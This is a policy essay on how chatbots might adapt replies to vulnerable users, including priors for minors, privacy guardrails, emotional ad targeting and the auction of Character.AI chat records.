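The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if a person has the condition than if they don't. Suppose people with an eating disorder are ten times as likely as others to write "I've skipped lunch all week", and that 4% of teenage girls and 0.5% of men in their fifties have one. At these invented rates, the message raises the chance of an eating disorder to 29% for a girl but only 5% for a man, so a chatbot might gently ask the girl about her eating and just suggest a quick sandwich to the man.

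Now suppose the man adds that he makes himself sick after dinner, and that people with an eating disorder are 50 times as likely to say this as people without one. If the two signs are independent, the chance that he has an eating disorder rises to about 72%, and the chatbot should respond to that higher risk. A gate turns a safeguard on or off by group alone, so one that covered only teenage girls would still exclude him. Xu and colleagues reject gates for this reason and write that "groups indicate where to look; situations determine what to do".

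Minors are their strongest case for keeping the prior, because age may be the only warning of the slow effect on a child's expectations about relationships. The system therefore has to give minors a higher baseline of protection in every conversation, even cheerful ones.

For minors, then, the prior works much more like a gate than the rest of the framework suggests. Being a minor can rule out a reply that an adult in the same situation could receive with caveats. Unlike a gate, the prior still lets the minor use the chatbot, and what she writes can raise her protection further.

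The framework still needs some form of age assurance to set the prior. A 13-year-old who claims to be 19 loses the higher baseline, just as she would get past an age gate.

### Four guardrails

Any system that reads people's conditions could easily become intrusive. Xu and colleagues set four limits on it.

*Minimal inference* means concluding only as much about a user as the reply requires. If a user says his neighbour is spying on him, a chatbot only needs to recognise that agreeing could strengthen a belief nobody has checked. It can avoid agreeing without deciding whether the user has psychosis.

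*No persistent classification* means that an assessment expires with the situation. If the chatbot stores "emotionally unstable" after a user has one bad night, it has created a new category of vulnerable users, with that user as its only member.

*Contestability* means that the user can disagree and that disagreeing changes what happens. A thumbs-down button that has no effect on the conversation wouldn't count.

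*Proportionality* means that the company should take stronger measures only when the danger is more serious, and *reversibility* means that it should prefer steps it can undo. Moving the sale price to the top of a reply is easy to undo, but sending a message to the user's sister isn't.

### Grief, drink, crisis and exhaustion

The framework's authors do not work through passing states one by one. Their rules might apply to four of them as follows:

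| | What the user has said | What the chatbot may infer | How the reply changes | When the change ends | How the user can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief | "My husband died last month. Should I accept this offer?" | She faces a large decision soon after a loss | It acknowledges the death, helps with the offer and asks whether she has to decide now | When she has decided about the house | "I'd planned to sell since last year" ends the talk of waiting |
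| Intoxication | "I've had a bottle of wine and I'm quitting. Email my boss." | She may feel differently tomorrow | It writes the email and offers to hold it overnight | The next morning | "I was joking about the wine" or "this can't wait" |
| Crisis | "I don't see the point of being here any more." | She may be thinking of suicide | It asks her directly, gives a crisis line and keeps talking | After a period fixed in advance, even if she changes the subject | "It's a song lyric" returns the chat to normal, with the crisis line still visible |
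| Exhaustion | "I've slept three hours. Is this loan okay?" | He may overlook a detail | It puts the total cost and the deadline first | At the end of the conversation, or sooner if he asks | "Give me the full version" |

Each row applies only when the user has mentioned the condition or said something alarming, because guesses from signs such as typing errors would often be wrong. Users who do neither get only the universal defaults.

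In the first row, when the change ends has little to do with when the condition ends. Grief can last for years, so a chatbot that waited for it to pass would treat the widow as fragile long after she had sold the house. In a crisis, ending the change with the conversation would be too early, because suicidal thoughts can return the same night. ChatGPT's safety summaries already do part of what the crisis row requires by carrying a warning forward for a limited time.

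As an example of the last row, suppose a new father writes at two in the morning, "The baby's been up every night and I've slept three hours. Is this car loan okay? I want to sign it now." The chatbot replies, "Congratulations, and I'm sorry about the nights. The car costs $21,500, but over 72 months you'd pay $28,008. The offer is open until Friday, so you could sign after some sleep."

"I'm tired, not stupid," he answers. "Give me the whole thing." The chatbot says, "Fair enough," and explains every clause to him without mentioning sleep again. On Thursday he asks which child seat fits the car and gets an ordinary answer.

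The chatbot relied on what he had told it, and he could have signed at any point. It would have broken the first guardrail if it had told him he was too exhausted to make decisions, and the second if it had simplified its answers for the rest of the month.

Any leading model could write those replies today, but it is much harder to recognise a condition that the user hasn't mentioned, or to know when it has ended. Xu and colleagues admit that their framework describes what systems should do and demands more than current systems reliably deliver. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), which proposes another way for chatbots to respond to vulnerable users, also concedes that current classifiers may not reliably distinguish a passing vulnerability from one tied to a person's sense of self-worth.

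### Advertisers want the same information

A system that detects when a user is exhausted and lonely could also help advertisers decide when to reach her. In 2017 The Australian newspaper obtained a 23-page Facebook document about young users. According to Dixit, in *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the document stated that algorithms could work out from posts and contacts when people as young as 14 felt "worthless", "anxious" or "stupid". It also described how advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost".

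Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* called the newspaper's premise misleading. The company said that it offered no tools to target people by emotional state, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. It conceded that the research had bypassed its review process.

Internal messages later cast doubt on the denial. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the US senator Chuck Grassley (2025) quoted a Facebook vice-president asking whether the company was unable to confirm that it didn't target people by insecurity or feelings. The deputy chief privacy officer replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." Wynn-Williams (2025), a former policy director at the company, alleged in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* that emotional targeting was widespread and that the company's research taught advertisers to use people's "temporary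 states of mind".

The messages show that senior staff could not rule the practice out, but they don't prove that it happened. The document alone, however, shows that a company with an incentive to please advertisers had studied when teenagers felt worst.

The best reply is to allow the detection of emotional states but forbid their use in targeting. In 2017 Kathryn Montgomery, a communication professor, demanded in Public Citizen's *Groups Call on Facebook to Disclose and Explain Its Collection* that marketers never use emotional states to target anyone, young or adult. This rule would apply to everyone by default.

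ChatGPT's advertising rules cover some of these situations. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* promises that advertisers can't see users' chats and that no ads will appear near topics such as mental health. OpenAI has to recognise conversations about mental health to keep that promise, so here the same kind of inference keeps advertisers away. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, explains that the topic of the current conversation determines the ads. The widow is asking about property, so an offer to buy her house for quick cash would match her conversation even if no one had targeted her grief.

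A company can also change its own rules. OpenAI's original announcement excluded ads near "sensitive or regulated topics", but Search Engine Journal noted in August 2026 that this wording no longer matched OpenAI's current policy. OpenAI now lets some health and financial advertisers into the programme if they meet its criteria, though their ads still can't appear near personal health conversations.

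A law would be harder to change, but regulators would struggle to enforce it. An ad system that learns from clicks may come to target tired users even if nobody labels them as tired. Testers could ask about selling a house from two matched accounts, only one of which mentions sleepless nights, and compare the ads. This would catch crude targeting but probably miss a system that relies on months of conversation, so a ban on use doesn't fully answer the objection as long as the same company reads the chats and sells the ads.

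### A record of distress can change hands

A company that runs out of money may try to sell its users' intimate records. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and put its platform up for auction, along with the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) states that users discussed suicidal thoughts with "therapist" characters in these chats, and that the records link the chats to risk scores for users the company had flagged.

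Users had reason to expect better, since the privacy policy said the company did not sell personal information for money. A Justice Department filing also quotes the chatbot calling itself "a safe, confidential space" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the opening bidder's agreement did not limit how the bidder could use the data or pass it on. The bid also depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again, according to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. In a statement carried by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), North Carolina's attorney general said that the court had ordered a privacy ombudsman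 to review any sale of user data.

On 2 December the company named the same bidder as the winner, for over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, on the grounds that the new owner will run the platform and users will keep their chats. It also promises no accounts of users under 18 will transfer. The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

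Excluding minors from the sale is a good but limited rule based on a user group. The sale still includes the account of a 30-year-old who told a "therapist" character that she wanted to die, and it may include the account of a 17-year-old who registered as an adult. The winning bid, which also covers the brand and the AI models, works out to less than $2 per adult US account.

The second guardrail partly addresses this problem, since a company can't sell a risk score it has already deleted. But deleting the scores while keeping the chats would achieve little, because a buyer could use a language model to produce new scores from the transcripts. Meaningful protection would require deleting old conversations, or a law that lets each user decide whether hers may move to a new owner. Even then, a company has to keep some recent warnings about suicide if it wants to act on them.

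Strangers may also read such records even if no one sells them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that reviews disturbing ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with them. Human review makes alerts more accurate, but the reviewer has to see what the user wrote. Collecting less data and storing it for less time reduces this loss of privacy but doesn't eliminate it.

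### Adults who don't want looking after

Many adults would resent a chatbot that treated them differently after a bad week. Xu and colleagues share this concern, and one of their principles is "respect for self-account", which means treating a user's description of her own life as evidence rather than a symptom. If the father says he is fine to read a contract, the chatbot should believe him unless it has a good reason not to.

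It also matters whether the chatbot changes its advice or takes away a choice. A friend who says "sleep on it" is giving an opinion, while one who hides your car keys is overruling you, which is justified if you are drunk and about to drive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, found that severely vulnerable people turn to AI during crises, including some who have strong support from others. It warns that putting a user's empowerment first in an acute crisis could do harm by delaying help. Outside such emergencies, a chatbot can nearly always give its opinion and leave the choice to the user.

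This reply works for the new father but much less well for attachment. Xu and colleagues argue that people who are becoming dependent on a chatbot usually feel that things are going well, so the system should step in gently before they complain. Suppose a widower says that his nightly talks are the best part of his day and asks the chatbot to stop mentioning his old friends. Respecting his account would mean doing as he asks, but the rule on attachment favours continuing to mention them. The framework has no clear way to decide between the two, and it gives a user's objections the least weight in cases of attachment, where he is most likely to object.

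Users also can't contest a change they don't know about, such as the chatbot becoming less affectionate towards the widower. But announcing every adjustment would be tiresome and sometimes insulting. A sensible compromise is to mention a change when it disadvantages the user, such as through a delay or a less affectionate tone, and not when it merely moves a number to the top of the page. The widower may still resent the change, and he might be right, because nobody has shown that making a chatbot less affectionate leaves an adult who values the relationship better off.

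### A chatbot that forgets can't see a slow decline

The second guardrail, that assessments should expire with the situation, conflicts with the framework's account of attachment. Xu and colleagues say that growing dependence is visible only across many conversations. Suppose the widow writes to the chatbot on three nights a week in March, five in April and seven in May, and mentions her sister less each month. No single conversation looks worrying, so the chatbot can notice the trend only if it keeps a record across conversations. A bankrupt company could sell that record.

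One compromise would be a score that fades over time. Each bad night adds one point, and each point loses half its value every two weeks, so a single bad night counts for only about 0.01 after three months. If the widow has one bad night a week, her score passes 2 on the third and levels off at about 3.4 after some months. Once the bad nights stop, the score takes about 11 days to fall from that level to below 2. A company that offered extra help above 2 would therefore start after a run of bad nights rather than after one, and stop soon after she recovered.

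The score is still a persistent classification, though a short-lived one. It would also miss the dependence that worries Xu and colleagues most, because evenings the user enjoys add no points. To detect that dependence, the company would have to track how often she writes and whom she mentions, which means monitoring people who seem happy. *Adaptive Capitulation* suggests research on tracking vulnerability across sessions, and acknowledges that this would raise its own privacy problems.

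The company could instead let the user notice changes herself. Once a month, the chatbot could offer to count from her existing chats how many nights she had written after midnight, show her the total, and then delete it. Seeing 26 nights in May might prompt her to phone her sister. But a user who is content with her evenings may never open the summary. If the company promises to forget the result, it has to accept that it will sometimes miss her decline, because reaching her anyway would require it to keep watching her.
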